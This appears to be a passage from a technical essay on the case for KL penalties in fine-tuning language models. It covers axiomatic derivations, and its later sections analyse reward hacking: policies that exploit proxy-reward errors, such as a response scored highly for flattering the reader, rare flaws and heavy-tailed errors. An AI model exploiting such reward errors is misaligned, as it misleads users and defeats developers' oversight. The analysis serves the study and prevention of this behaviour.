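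Developers can therefore have ordinary reasons for wanting a spread-out policy. But this example doesn't include a reference policy or an exponential, so defending π* requires more specific axioms.

### Axioms for ranking policies

McAlinn and Takanashi propose four axioms for a person who has seen the data and must now rank policies:

1. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it is continuous under mixing.
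2. A policy with a lower expected loss ranks higher, other things being equal.
3. Her ranking is sequentially coherent, so it does not depend on how the data are batched.
4. Separability: if a problem consists of two parts whose losses add, and the reference policy treats the parts independently, then the optimal policy also treats them independently. In addition, the ranking of policies that treat the parts independently depends only on how their components rank.

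They add two assumptions. The first is that she ranks policies by the sum

(expected loss under π) + β · D(π‖π0)

where D is a strictly convex penalty that equals zero at the reference. The second is that D is an f-divergence with some convex function g.

Under Axiom 4, when two problems are unrelated, a comparison between two policies for the first cannot depend on which policy is held fixed for the second. The losses add, so only the penalty could introduce such a dependence. McAlinn and Takanashi infer that the penalty for the two problems together must be the sum of the separate penalties. They then claim that KL is the only f-divergence with this property. With KL as the penalty, the optimum has the Gibbs form.

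As worded, their second axiom says that a policy whose expected loss is no higher than another's must rank at least as high, and the phrase "all else is equal" qualifies only the case of strict preference. Always answering C has a lower expected loss than π*, so it would have to rank at least as high as π*, but the criterion ranks π* strictly higher. The axiom is compatible with the criterion only if "all else is equal" applies to both weak and strict preference, so that the axiom compares only policies with the same penalty.

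A more important limitation is that the penalty doesn't follow from the axioms. McAlinn and Takanashi acknowledge that they assume the form of the criterion. Someone who sees no reason to give up reward to stay near π0, for instance because she ranks policies by expected reward alone, can accept all four axioms and reject the first assumption. They try to prove only that a person who already accepts such a trade-off, with an f-divergence as the penalty, must use KL. Their proof of this doesn't use Axiom 3.

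### Reverse KL also adds

The second step of the proof contains an error. McAlinn and Takanashi use a standard argument about functional equations to conclude that, for a penalty that adds over independent problems, g(t) must be a multiple of t·log t plus a multiple of t − 1. They omit −log t, which is convex and equals zero at t = 1. It gives the divergence KL(π0‖π), called reverse KL because it swaps the two policies. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so reverse KL adds over independent problems just as KL does. Any sum of positive multiples of the two also adds over independent problems.

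Nevertheless, reverse KL fails the part of Axiom 4 that the proof leaves unused. Take a problem with two options, whose losses are 0 and 1, a uniform reference, and β = 1. With reverse KL as the penalty, the optimal policy chooses the better option with probability 0.707. Now take two unrelated copies of this problem. Solving them separately would give the pair of better options a probability of 0.707 × 0.707, or 0.500. Solving them as one problem with four pairs of options gives something else:

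| Pair of options | Total loss | Solved separately | Solved jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both better | 0 | 0.500 | 0.554 |
| Better in the first problem only | 1 | 0.207 | 0.172 |
| Better in the second problem only | 1 | 0.207 | 0.172 |
| Both worse | 2 | 0.086 | 0.102 |

The joint solution makes the choices in two unrelated problems depend on each other. Adding the second problem raises the probability of choosing well in the first from 0.707 to 0.726. That probability is 0.763 when the policy also chooses well in the second problem and 0.628 when it does not. With the KL penalty, the probability of choosing well is 0.731 in either problem and 0.534 in both, which is exactly the product of the two unrounded probabilities.

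A sound proof can start from the requirement that the optimal policy treats unrelated problems independently. Assume that g is differentiable and that every option keeps some probability. At the optimum for β = 1, the derivative g′ of an option's ratio π/π0 equals a constant minus the option's loss. Let an option in the first problem have the ratio a, and an option in the second have the ratio b. If the joint optimum treats the problems independently, their pair has the ratio ab. The losses add, so

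g′(ab) = g′(a) + g′(b) + constant

If each problem also contains an option with a ratio of 1, the constant must be −g′(1). Suitable losses and reference policies can produce any positive a and b, so this is the same equation that followed from sequential coherence in the uniqueness proof for beliefs, and again only the logarithm solves it. For reverse KL, g′(t) = −1/t, and the equation fails unless a or b is 1.

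McAlinn and Takanashi's conclusion therefore still holds, although their proof does not establish it. Among differentiable f-divergences, requiring unrelated problems to be treated independently is equivalent to requiring sequential coherence. Ratios multiply both when one option is updated twice and when two unrelated options are paired.

The restriction to f-divergences still needs a defence. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) starts from one set of axioms and derives the f-divergences, then the Rényi divergences (another family that adds over independent problems), then KL, adding an independence requirement at each step. It shows that the f-divergences are the only additive penalties whose minimization is compatible with Bayesian conditioning. This is a good reason to adopt the restriction for inference, but a developer who doesn't regard the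 policy as a belief would need a different one.

### Where separability is reasonable

Axiom 4, separability, seems most clearly reasonable for separate prompts, but this case doesn't favor KL over other divergences. A request for a recipe and a request for a proof are unrelated, and the answer to one shouldn't depend on the answer to the other. Developers usually average the reward and the penalty over prompts, and the model samples its response to each prompt independently. The exact optimum for each prompt is then the same whether developers consider it alone or with the others, whichever divergence they use. Training can still connect the prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

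It has more force within a single response. Suppose one message asks two unrelated questions, the reference model answers them independently, and the reward is the sum of a score for each answer. The table shows that the policy would correlate the answers under reverse KL. A user who asked both questions together would be more likely to get the better answer to the first than a user who asked it alone. This seems hard to defend, so anyone who wants one penalty for all such messages has a good reason to choose KL.

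The tokens of an ordinary response (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time) rarely meet the conditions of Axiom 4. The value of "not" depends on the rest of the sentence, and the reference model's probabilities for each token depend on the earlier ones. The same problem arises with agents whose actions interact. Suppose two agents can each edit a shared file or wait, and they receive a reward of 1 if exactly one of them edits it. This reward isn't a sum over agents, so Axiom 4 places no condition on the policy. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal joint policy gives each of the two successful combinations a probability of 0.366. Agents that choose independently cannot follow this policy. Their best option is for each to toss a fair coin, which succeeds half the time and lowers the objective from 0.620 to 0.5.

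McAlinn and Takanashi hold that if a problem has no credible division into independent parts, as with global constraints, ranking losses or interactions in a network, coherence does not single out KL and another penalty may be appropriate. But if the developers want a single penalty for all problems, Axiom 4 can determine it through the problems that do have independent parts, and they can then use it everywhere. If they are willing to choose a penalty for each problem, the result for problems with independent parts does not constrain their choice for the others.

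Rewards for diversity conflict with the first assumption. In the earlier example with two readers, the developers added a bonus of 1 if the responses differed. If they also keep the KL penalty at β = 1, the best policy is (0.300, 0.360, 0.340), which is slightly more even than π*. A response's contribution now depends on how often the policy gives it, so the objective is no longer an expected loss plus a divergence from the reference. The developers could count the bonus as part of the penalty, but the combined penalty would not add over independent problems.

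### Computing the optimum token by token

For dependent tokens, KL's chain rule is more useful than its additivity. It splits the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses into a sum over steps. Each term is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the beginnings that the policy produces. The expected reward is an average over the same beginnings, so the best way to continue a given beginning doesn't depend on how likely that beginning was.

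This makes it possible to solve the problem backwards from the end of the response. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the general solution. (Their resource parameter β is the inverse of the temperature β used here.) Let the value of a complete response be its reward. The value of an unfinished response s is

V(s) = β · log Σ π0(x | s) · exp( V(s, x)/β )

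where the sum runs over possible next tokens x. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(V(s, x)/β) and rescales.

Suppose response A begins with one token, and B and C share a different first token. The reference policy chooses the shared token with probability 0.4, then continues to B with probability 0.75 and to C with probability 0.25. After the shared token, the value is log(0.75 · e + 0.25 · e²), or 1.357. This is more than 1.25, the average reward under the reference, because the optimal policy also improves the next choice. The weights are therefore 0.6 for A's first token and 0.4 · exp(1.357) = 1.554 for the shared token, which sum to 2.154, the normalizing constant found earlier. The optimal policy chooses the shared token with probability 0.722 and then continues to C with probability 0.475. The product is 0.343, which matches the probability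 of C when the optimal policy is computed over whole responses.

A chi-squared penalty lacks this property. With half the chi-squared divergence over whole responses as the penalty, the optimal policy was (0.300, 0.450, 0.250), which continues to C with probability 0.357 after the shared token. If the developers applied the same penalty only from that point onwards, the optimal probability of C would be 0.438. The two probabilities differ because the original plan still depends on response A, even though A is no longer possible after the shared token.

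Reverse KL also has a chain rule, but it averages over beginnings drawn from the reference policy, while the expected reward averages over beginnings drawn from the trained policy. The best continuation therefore depends on how much more or less likely training has made its beginning. This is why the two unrelated problems interfered with each other under reverse KL, even though the total penalty was the sum of their separate penalties.

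Ortega and Braun also let the temperature vary from step to step, so the agent can put more effort into some decisions than others. To keep the overall policy the same, the rewards at each step must change to compensate. For fine-tuning, the chain rule seems a better argument for KL than separability is. It applies when tokens depend on one another, and its underlying condition, that a plan should still look best when the time comes to carry it out, is attractive for text that a model produces in order.

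### Pessimism about the state of the world

Economists arrived at KL penalties by another route. Hansen and Sargent wanted to describe a person who has a best guess q about the state of the world but doesn't fully trust it. She values a plan f at

min over p of [ (expected utility of f under p) + θ · KL(p‖q) ]

as if an adversary chose the probabilities to hurt her but had to pay for moving them away from q. A higher θ means more trust in q. Economists call these multiplier preferences.

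Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derives the KL term from axioms about choice. He begins with variational preferences, a class characterized by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, in which the adversary's penalty can be almost any convex function of p. He then adds Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans have the same consequences unless some event occurs, a person's preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. If at least three disjoint events matter to the person, the only variational preferences that satisfy the principle are multiplier preferences, with expected utility as a limiting case.

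The proof again leads to an exponential. Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that she ranks plans by the average, under q, of some function ψ of utility. Under variational preferences, adding the same amount of utility in every state also leaves the ranking unchanged. Both conditions hold only if, for every k, ψ(u + k) equals a positive multiple of ψ(u) plus a constant. The concave functions that satisfy this are linear or have the form −exp(−u/θ), up to scale and a constant. In the exponential case, the average ranks plans exactly as the criterion with the KL term does. Unlike McAlinn and Takanashi, Strzalecki doesn't need to assume an f-divergence.

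But the distribution p describes states of the world, not the person's own choices. If A, B and C were three states with probabilities π0 and utilities 0, 1 and 2, then at θ = 1 the worst-case distribution would be (0.829, 0.152, 0.019). It has the Gibbs form with the sign reversed, so it favors the bad outcomes, and nobody would want a model to choose its responses this way. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) adapt the coherence theorem of Bissiri and colleagues to this setting and show that KL is the only f-divergence for which the worst-case distribution updates coherently, but this result is also about a pessimistic belief.

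A person with multiplier preferences can have a reason to randomize. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a woman with these preferences considers the colors equally likely. A correct bet is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and θ = 1. Betting on red has a value of 0.380. If she tosses a fair coin to choose a color, she wins half the time whatever the urn contains, and the value rises to 0.5. Developers unsure which of two responses readers would prefer could hedge the same way. However, the even split comes from the symmetry of the bet and involves neither a reference policy nor the exponential of a known reward.

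McAlinn and Takanashi cite this literature in support of their first assumption. The formulas look alike, but in Strzalecki's theorem an imagined adversary chooses the minimizing distribution, whereas in their criterion a person chooses it as a policy. His theorem therefore does not prove that someone choosing a policy should penalize its distance from a reference.

Unlike most temperatures, the parameter θ can be inferred from a person's choices. Strzalecki shows how to estimate it from the amount that a person would pay to bet on an urn with known proportions rather than one with unknown proportions. To estimate β similarly, one could ask developers how much expected reward they would give up for particular reductions in divergence. Their answers would describe their preferences but would not show that those preferences were wise.

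### Limited attention

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) considers a person who does not know what her options are worth but can learn more before choosing. Learning subtracts from her payoff λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty, as measured by entropy. Matějka and McKay motivate this penalty by imagining that she asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which reduces her payoff. Once she has learned what she considers worth learning, she chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

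If the options' true payoffs are v, she chooses option i with a probability proportional to

P⁰(i) · exp(v(i)/λ)

where P⁰(i) is how often she chooses option i on average over all the situations she might face. This is the Gibbs form, but the randomness comes from the imperfect information she bought. Once she has that information, she has no need to randomize.

The KL term in this model applies to the person's own choices, as a policy requires. It measures how far her choice probabilities in each situation are from her average choice probabilities, and then averages over situations. Those average probabilities are the baseline, and they are determined by the optimization itself. Suppose response D suits 70% of requests and response E suits the other 30%, a suitable response is worth 1 and an unsuitable one 0, and λ = 1. The optimal strategy gives D to 97.4% of the first kind of request and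 83.6% of the second, so the baseline for D is 93.3%. If the first kind made up more than 73.1% of requests, the optimal strategy would be to give D every time without reading the request. With a fixed uniform reference instead, the Gibbs policy would give the suitable response to 73.1% of requests of either kind.

In fine-tuning, π0 comes from earlier training, and developers don't choose it to minimize information costs. They, at least, also know the reward function. Under the same conditions in the running example, the inattentive person has nothing to find out and always answers C. Rational inattention therefore supports the exponential form for a different problem, in which an agent has to discover which situation it is in.

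Matějka and McKay also characterize the form through two conditions on choice probabilities, without mentioning costs. First, the odds between two options must stay the same if only the consequences of other options change. Second, if two options have the same consequence, the odds between them must not depend on what that consequence is. When a person sometimes chooses each of at least three options, these conditions hold if and only if the probability of each option is proportional to a fixed weight times the exponential of some utility. One could test a trained model for this pattern. A method that divides rewards by their spread, as GRPO does, could violate the first condition, since changing one option's reward would change the scale for the others. But passing the test would not show that a model ought to choose this way.

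The exponential in this account also depends on the entropy-based cost. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) allow other information costs. They find that, for a given prior over situations, the resulting choice probabilities can match those of any model in which a person adds random noise to each option's value and picks the highest, and the exponential form comes from only one such model.

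### The cost of deciding

Ortega and Braun's derivation comes closest to the situation of a policy. They assign a cost to changing how a decision-maker would otherwise choose. They assume that the cost of narrowing her options depends only on the probability of the options that remain, that the costs of successive steps add, and that the cost is higher when the remaining options are less probable. The cost must then be proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. In the running example at β = 1, narrowing π0 down to C has a cost of log 10, or 2.303. Ruling out A first has a cost of 0.916, and then ruling out B has a cost of 1.386, which gives the same total up to rounding.

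These axioms cover only the exclusion of options, while π* excludes none. To extend the account, Ortega and Braun assign each option a potential equal to −β times the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant, and treat the reward as a reduction in that potential. This multiplies the option's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, which gives the Gibbs form. They then show that this form maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The extension is natural, but it depends on the claim that rewards lower potentials, which the axioms do not imply.

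The KL term here compares an agent's final choice probabilities with its initial ones, just as the penalty in fine-tuning compares π with π0, but the reasons for the penalty differ. Ortega and Braun have in mind an antelope that must pick a direction before a predator reaches it and does not have time to consider every path. A fine-tuned language model does roughly the same computation for each token whether its policy is close to the reference or far from it. Longer training does take more computation, but developers do it only once, and KL(π‖π0) does not measure that computation.

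Ortega and Braun's account fits better when a system searches at the time of use. They show that the exponential rule approaches the result of drawing several samples and keeping the best, with the inverse temperature corresponding to the number of samples. This is a weak form of agreement, because both methods choose the best option almost every time as that number grows. With few samples they can differ considerably. Drawing four responses from π0 and keeping the one with the highest reward gives (0.130, 0.527, 0.344), which has almost the same share of C as π* but less than half the share of A.

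Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, offer a related interpretation in which a person must make an effort to bring about the outcome she wants, and the disutility of that effort is subtracted from her payoff. They characterize a disutility function axiomatically and obtain the standard exponential choice rule as a special case. This, too, concerns the distribution of a person's own actions. For developers, it would justify the KL penalty if departing from the reference policy caused disutility of that form, for example because unfamiliar behavior takes more work to check. The axioms do not establish that this disutility grows like KL, which is an empirical question.

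Weaker assumptions about costs allow many penalties besides KL. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) models a decision as a series of small steps, each moving probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and requires only that every step increase the cost. If the reference is uniform, both KL and the chi-squared divergence meet this requirement. A developer who prefers KL because deciding is costly therefore also needs to explain why the costs of successive steps should add.

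## Calculations with a reward that is partly wrong

The arguments from coherence and from axioms about choice take the reward as given. Developers usually have only a proxy reward, which differs from the value they care about in ways they don't fully know. Under the Gibbs form, the damage from these errors depends on how they are distributed, and a few simple cases show how much it can vary.

### Why a loss cannot miss its target

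In a loss-based update, the parameter is defined as the value that minimizes the expected loss, so the update succeeds if the posterior concentrates on that value. This holds even if the statistician uses a likelihood she knows to be wrong. According to Bissiri and colleagues, she is then only expressing interest in the parameter value that brings her model closest to the truth in KL divergence. She may later regret her choice of loss, but there is no separate standard for judging the update.

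Developers do have a separate standard. In the running example, π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the rewards are (0, 1, 2), and we again suppose that C scores 2 only because it flatters the reader. If the true values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, the expected true value is the probability of B.

| β | Expected proxy reward | Probability of C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
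| 2 | 0.760 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.343 | 0.379 |
| 0.5 | 1.587 | 0.660 | 0.268 |
| Approaching 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The worst outcome here is a policy concentrated on the proxy's maximizer, though for a posterior such concentration would be success. The expected true value peaks at 0.380, near β = 1.12, and falls as β decreases further. For any Gibbs policy, as 1/β increases, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and the true value under the current policy. This covariance is 0.15 under π0, zero at the peak and negative afterwards. If a proxy agrees with the true value on typical responses, the first steps of optimization therefore help, but that agreement is little evidence about the later steps.

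Statisticians who distrust their model often temper the update by giving the loss a weight w below 1, as SafeBayes does. With w = 0.5, six patients who wait 3, 3, 4, 4, 11 and 11 minutes give the same posterior as three patients who wait 3, 4 and 11 minutes with w = 1. Learning is therefore half as fast, which helps if the model overstates how much each observation reveals, but that is a different problem from a partly wrong reward. With any positive weight, the odds in favor of the candidate with the lowest expected loss in a fixed set still grow without limit as patients arrive.

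Raising β changes the formula in the same way, but no further data arrive to move the policy the rest of the way, so the temperature determines where it stops. In the table, β = 2 limits the flattery but also gives up part of the available improvement. No value of β brings the probability of C below its starting 10%.

### Errors that are independent of the true value

In the most favorable case, the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed when responses come from π0. Because exp(proxy/β) is the product of exp(value/β) and exp(error/β), multiplying π0 by it keeps the value and the error independent and shifts each separately. Multiplying a normal density with variance s² by exp(v/β) raises its mean by s²/β and leaves its variance unchanged, so the expected true value rises by its variance divided by β at every temperature.

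Suppose the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 4. At β = 1, the expected proxy reward rises by 5 and the expected true value by 1, so four fifths of the apparent gain is error. Halving β doubles the gain in true value, but the error still wastes much of the permitted departure from π0. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is 2.5, and with an error-free reward, the expected true value would have risen by 2.24 at the same divergence.

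The normal shape matters less than the independence. Whatever the two distributions, the factor for the error cancels when one works out the distribution of the true value, so optimization raises the true value as long as Z is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the limiting case as a theorem. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound, its expectation grows without limit as β approaches zero. (A distribution is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast. For tails that are exactly exponential, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, so the theorem really needs tails that shrink faster than any exponential.)

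Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that a natural weaker assumption, that the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value, does not guarantee that the average true value grows without limit as we condition on ever higher proxy rewards. In their counterexample, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They give the limit of the average true value as 0, the reference average. It should be 1, because among responses with noisy rewards, those with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy reward, but the counterexample still works because the limit is finite.

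Moving the noise to poor responses makes the result worse. Suppose the error has variance 4 for true values between −2 and −1, which covers 14% of responses under π0, and is zero elsewhere. As β falls, the expected true value of the Gibbs policy rises from 0 to 0.43 at β = 2 and 0.72 at β = 1, then drops to −0.60 at β = 0.5 and approaches −1 as β approaches zero. Each poor response's score is right on average, but the highest scores go to the poor responses that the proxy overrated most by chance.

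### A rare flaw

Now suppose the proxy is accurate except on some flawed responses, which have a total probability of one in a million under π0 and a reward 10 higher than all the others. At β = 1, the exponential multiplies their probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, before normalization, and the policy gives them a total probability of 2.2%. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, and their total probability is 99.8%.

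The flawed set's share of the policy rises abruptly as β falls, from 21% at β = 0.8 to 95% at β = 0.6. It reaches half when β equals the excess reward divided by the logarithm of the set's rarity, here 10/log(1,000,000), or 0.72. Rarity offers little protection because it enters only through its logarithm. If the flaw were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to 0.48.

Developers are unlikely to find such a flaw by sampling from the reference model. Ten thousand samples would have about a 1% chance of containing a flawed response. The KL divergence is also little help in detecting the flaw, since at β = 1 it is 0.19, less than the 0.30 in the running example at the same temperature.

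### Errors with a heavy tail

In the worst case, the proxy can overrate a response by any amount, and large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that under π0 the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average error is then 1.5. But unless the true value falls enough to offset the errors, Z, the average of exp(proxy/β) under π0, is infinite for every β, because exp(x/β) grows much faster than 1/x³ shrinks.

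The general Bayesian update needs a finite normalizing constant, and Bissiri and colleagues make the decision maker responsible for choosing a loss that provides one. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the constant is infinite, so the Gibbs policy does not exist and a developer cannot use the coherence theorem to justify it.

The objective J is still defined for many policies, but it has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a large threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. In the example, with c = 10 and t = 1,000, one response in a hundred has an error above 1,000, the average error rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the new policy differs from π0 in about one response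 in 100,000. The average error again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003.

This proof does not assume independence. To apply it to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume only that adding a token has a predictable effect on the text and that the reward depends on the finished text. They also prove that a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the KL divergence is small. If the true value is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays at the level of the reference policy. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

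They obtain a similar result for conditioning on a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its average under π0 as the threshold rises, because a very high score is then evidence of a large error and almost no evidence of a high true value. This matters for the Bayesian reading because a high score, unlike "optimality", is an event that anyone can observe.

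The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They think the failure is more likely if developers adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. A model that already exploits errors can then raise its score by making those errors more severe without making them more frequent.

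The heavy-tailed case cannot strictly occur in a model that limits the length of its texts, because the set of possible texts is finite and so the reward has a maximum. The limit doesn't help much if that maximum is very high. Capping the errors in the example at 100 makes Z finite, but at β = 1 the policy puts about 97% of its probability on responses at the cap, which have a total probability of one in a million under π0, so the example becomes a case of a rare flaw with a larger reward.

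Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed reward can still have errors that depend on the true value, or a rare flaw that neither the sampling nor the search found.

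Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. A checker that returns 0 or 1 does this automatically. But bounding can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

### What a chi-squared penalty changes

The optimum under half the chi-squared divergence is linear in the reward. In the rare-flaw example at β = 1, it therefore multiplies the probability of the flawed set by 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty, so the flawed set accounts for 11 responses in a million. At β = 0.5 the factor is 21. In the heavy-tailed example, the optimum now exists because errors with a tail of 1/x³ have a finite variance, and at β = 1 the average error rises by 0.75. If the variance were infinite, as with a tail of 1/x^1.5, the construction of Kwa and colleagues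 would defeat the chi-squared penalty too.

The same penalty would also limit the probability of a rare response that deserved its high reward, such as a correct proof that π0 almost never produces. The penalty is the same whether the high reward is correct or mistaken, so the case for using it depends on how much developers know about the reward of rare responses.

If they learned the reward from data, they know little, and chi-squared measures how little. The average error under a policy π equals the average under π0 of the error times the ratio π/π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

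√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under π0)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π0. A reward model that is accurate on samples from π0 is therefore still fairly accurate on samples from π if χ² is small. A small KL divergence gives no such assurance. In the rare-flaw example at β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.19 and χ² is 464.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turn this inequality into a guarantee for training on human comparisons. Their algorithm, χPO, changes direct preference optimization only by adding π/π0 to the logarithm of π/π0. This corresponds to penalizing the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. The KL term only keeps every probability positive, and the guarantee is the same if that term has a much smaller weight.

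Suppose the algorithm learns from n comparisons of responses drawn from π0, and let π be any policy one would like to match. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a suitable β, the expected reward of the trained policy falls short of π's by at most a constant times

√( C · log|Π| / n )

where |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from and C = 1 + χ² measures how well samples from π0 cover π. A guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the policy to be matched is called a single-policy guarantee. For direct preference optimization, the known guarantees depend on the least well covered policy in the whole class. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on C, which developers do not know.

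Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions. Under π0, a safe action has probability 1/2, two rare actions have probability 1/(2n) each, and the fourth has the remaining probability. The safe action has reward 1/2, one of the rare actions has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. With substantial probability, the n comparisons include neither rare action, so the learner cannot tell from the data which of them is good and may choose the wrong one. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy takes the wrong rare action 60% of the time and has an average reward of 0.20. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the policy takes that action 3.5% of the time and has an average reward of 0.48. Tuning β separately for each penalty narrows the gap, with best averages of 0.42 for KL and 0.49 for chi-squared.

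The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward, and that the class of policies contains the optimal policy for that reward. It therefore protects against errors from having too few comparisons. If the people who made the comparisons like flattery, the "true" reward in the theorem includes a reward for flattery.

### Proxies that correlate with the true value

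Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make no assumption about where the proxy came from. They assume only that the proxy and the true value have a correlation ρ > 0 under the reference policy. Measure the gains in proxy reward and true value in units of their standard deviations under π0. Then for any policy that gives no probability to responses outside the reference's range,

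gain in true value ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

This follows from splitting the standardized proxy into ρ times the standardized true value and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true value under π0. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can rise by at most the square root in the formula.

In the flattery example, ρ is 0.49. The chi-squared policy at β = 1 is (0.300, 0.450, 0.250), which raises the true value from 0.30 to 0.45. This rise of 0.150 exceeds the 0.080 that the bound guarantees. The KL-regularized policy at β = 1 raises the true value by 0.079, and the bound guarantees 0.065. The bound covers policies trained with either penalty, but only a chi-squared penalty controls the term in the bound.

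Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting √χ² from the proxy reward, with a weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This guarantees that the true value won't fall below the reference level if the bound is at least zero, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee any improvement. For agents that act over many steps, χ² must compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a bound, because small changes in each action can lead an agent into very different situations. For a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

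Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier guarantee weak in the worst case. They solve directly for the policy that does best against the least favorable true value with a given correlation. Their bound, in the same units, is

gain in true value ≥ ρ · (gain in proxy) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

The second term no longer penalizes the part of χ² needed to optimize the proxy efficiently. For a policy linear in the reward, that part is all of χ², so the bound becomes exact. It gives 0.150 for the chi-squared policy above. On the flattery example, their method gives the policy (0, 0.6, 0.4), which has a true value of 0.6, compared with 0.380 for the best KL-regularized policy.

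The covariance rule explains this. As long as every probability stays positive, a linear policy raises the true value by the covariance between the true value and the proxy under the reference policy π0, divided by β. Developers can estimate that covariance by drawing samples from π0 and judging them. The effect of a Gibbs policy on the true value depends on covariances under policies that nobody has sampled yet.

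Both methods need a value for ρ, however, and their results depend heavily on it. Suppose that the proxy has standard deviation 1 and is perfect except for an excess of 10 on one response in a million. The correct weight on √χ² is then 0.01. Raising the share of flawed responses by p raises both the expected proxy reward and the penalty by 10p, so a policy that changes only this gains nothing. But developers who estimate ρ from ten thousand samples will usually see no flawed response. They will conclude that ρ is 1 and set the weight to zero, so no penalty will limit how far the policy exploits the flaw.

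### Coherence and protection pull apart

Chi-squared penalties give better guarantees than KL in these settings, and they violate sequential coherence. The two facts are connected, because resetting the reference between rounds moves a chi-squared policy towards the Gibbs form and gradually removes the protection. In the rare-flaw example at β = 1, the flawed set receives 0.0011% of responses after one round, 0.1% if developers split the reward equally over ten rounds, and 1.4% if they split it over a hundred. With the KL penalty, it receives 2.2% however they divide the reward.

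Although the posterior from one Bayesian update can serve as the prior for the next, an intermediate policy cannot replace the reference in the bounds above. Those bounds concern departures from the distribution on which someone checked the proxy, and the intermediate policy alone does not identify that distribution. Developers who use a chi-squared penalty for protection should keep measuring divergence from the original reference until they have checked the proxy on samples from a newer one.

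### Replies in favor of KL

A defender of KL can say that the fault lies in trusting an uncertain reward, and that developers can correct the reward itself. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, lower each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, then use the ordinary Gibbs policy. They prove that this pessimistic version needs coverage of only the optimal policy, and that the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. In the four-action example, reducing the estimated rewards of the two unseen actions by 1 raises the KL-regularized policy's average at β = 0.1 from 0.20 to 0.497, higher than the chi-squared penalty achieved at any temperature.

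In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage condition for divergences with a strongly convex function, which include chi-squared but not KL. They also prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable for KL. These results favor these divergences over KL, but they measure each shortfall on the regularized objective, which includes the penalty. A policy can come close to the optimum of a heavily penalized objective and earn little more reward than π0, so these rates do not show which penalty yields the better policy.

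*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the pessimistic result to KL(π0‖π), called reverse KL in the earlier sections. Reverse KL violates the separability axiom and sequential coherence, so a penalty can evidently have a good statistical guarantee without being coherent.

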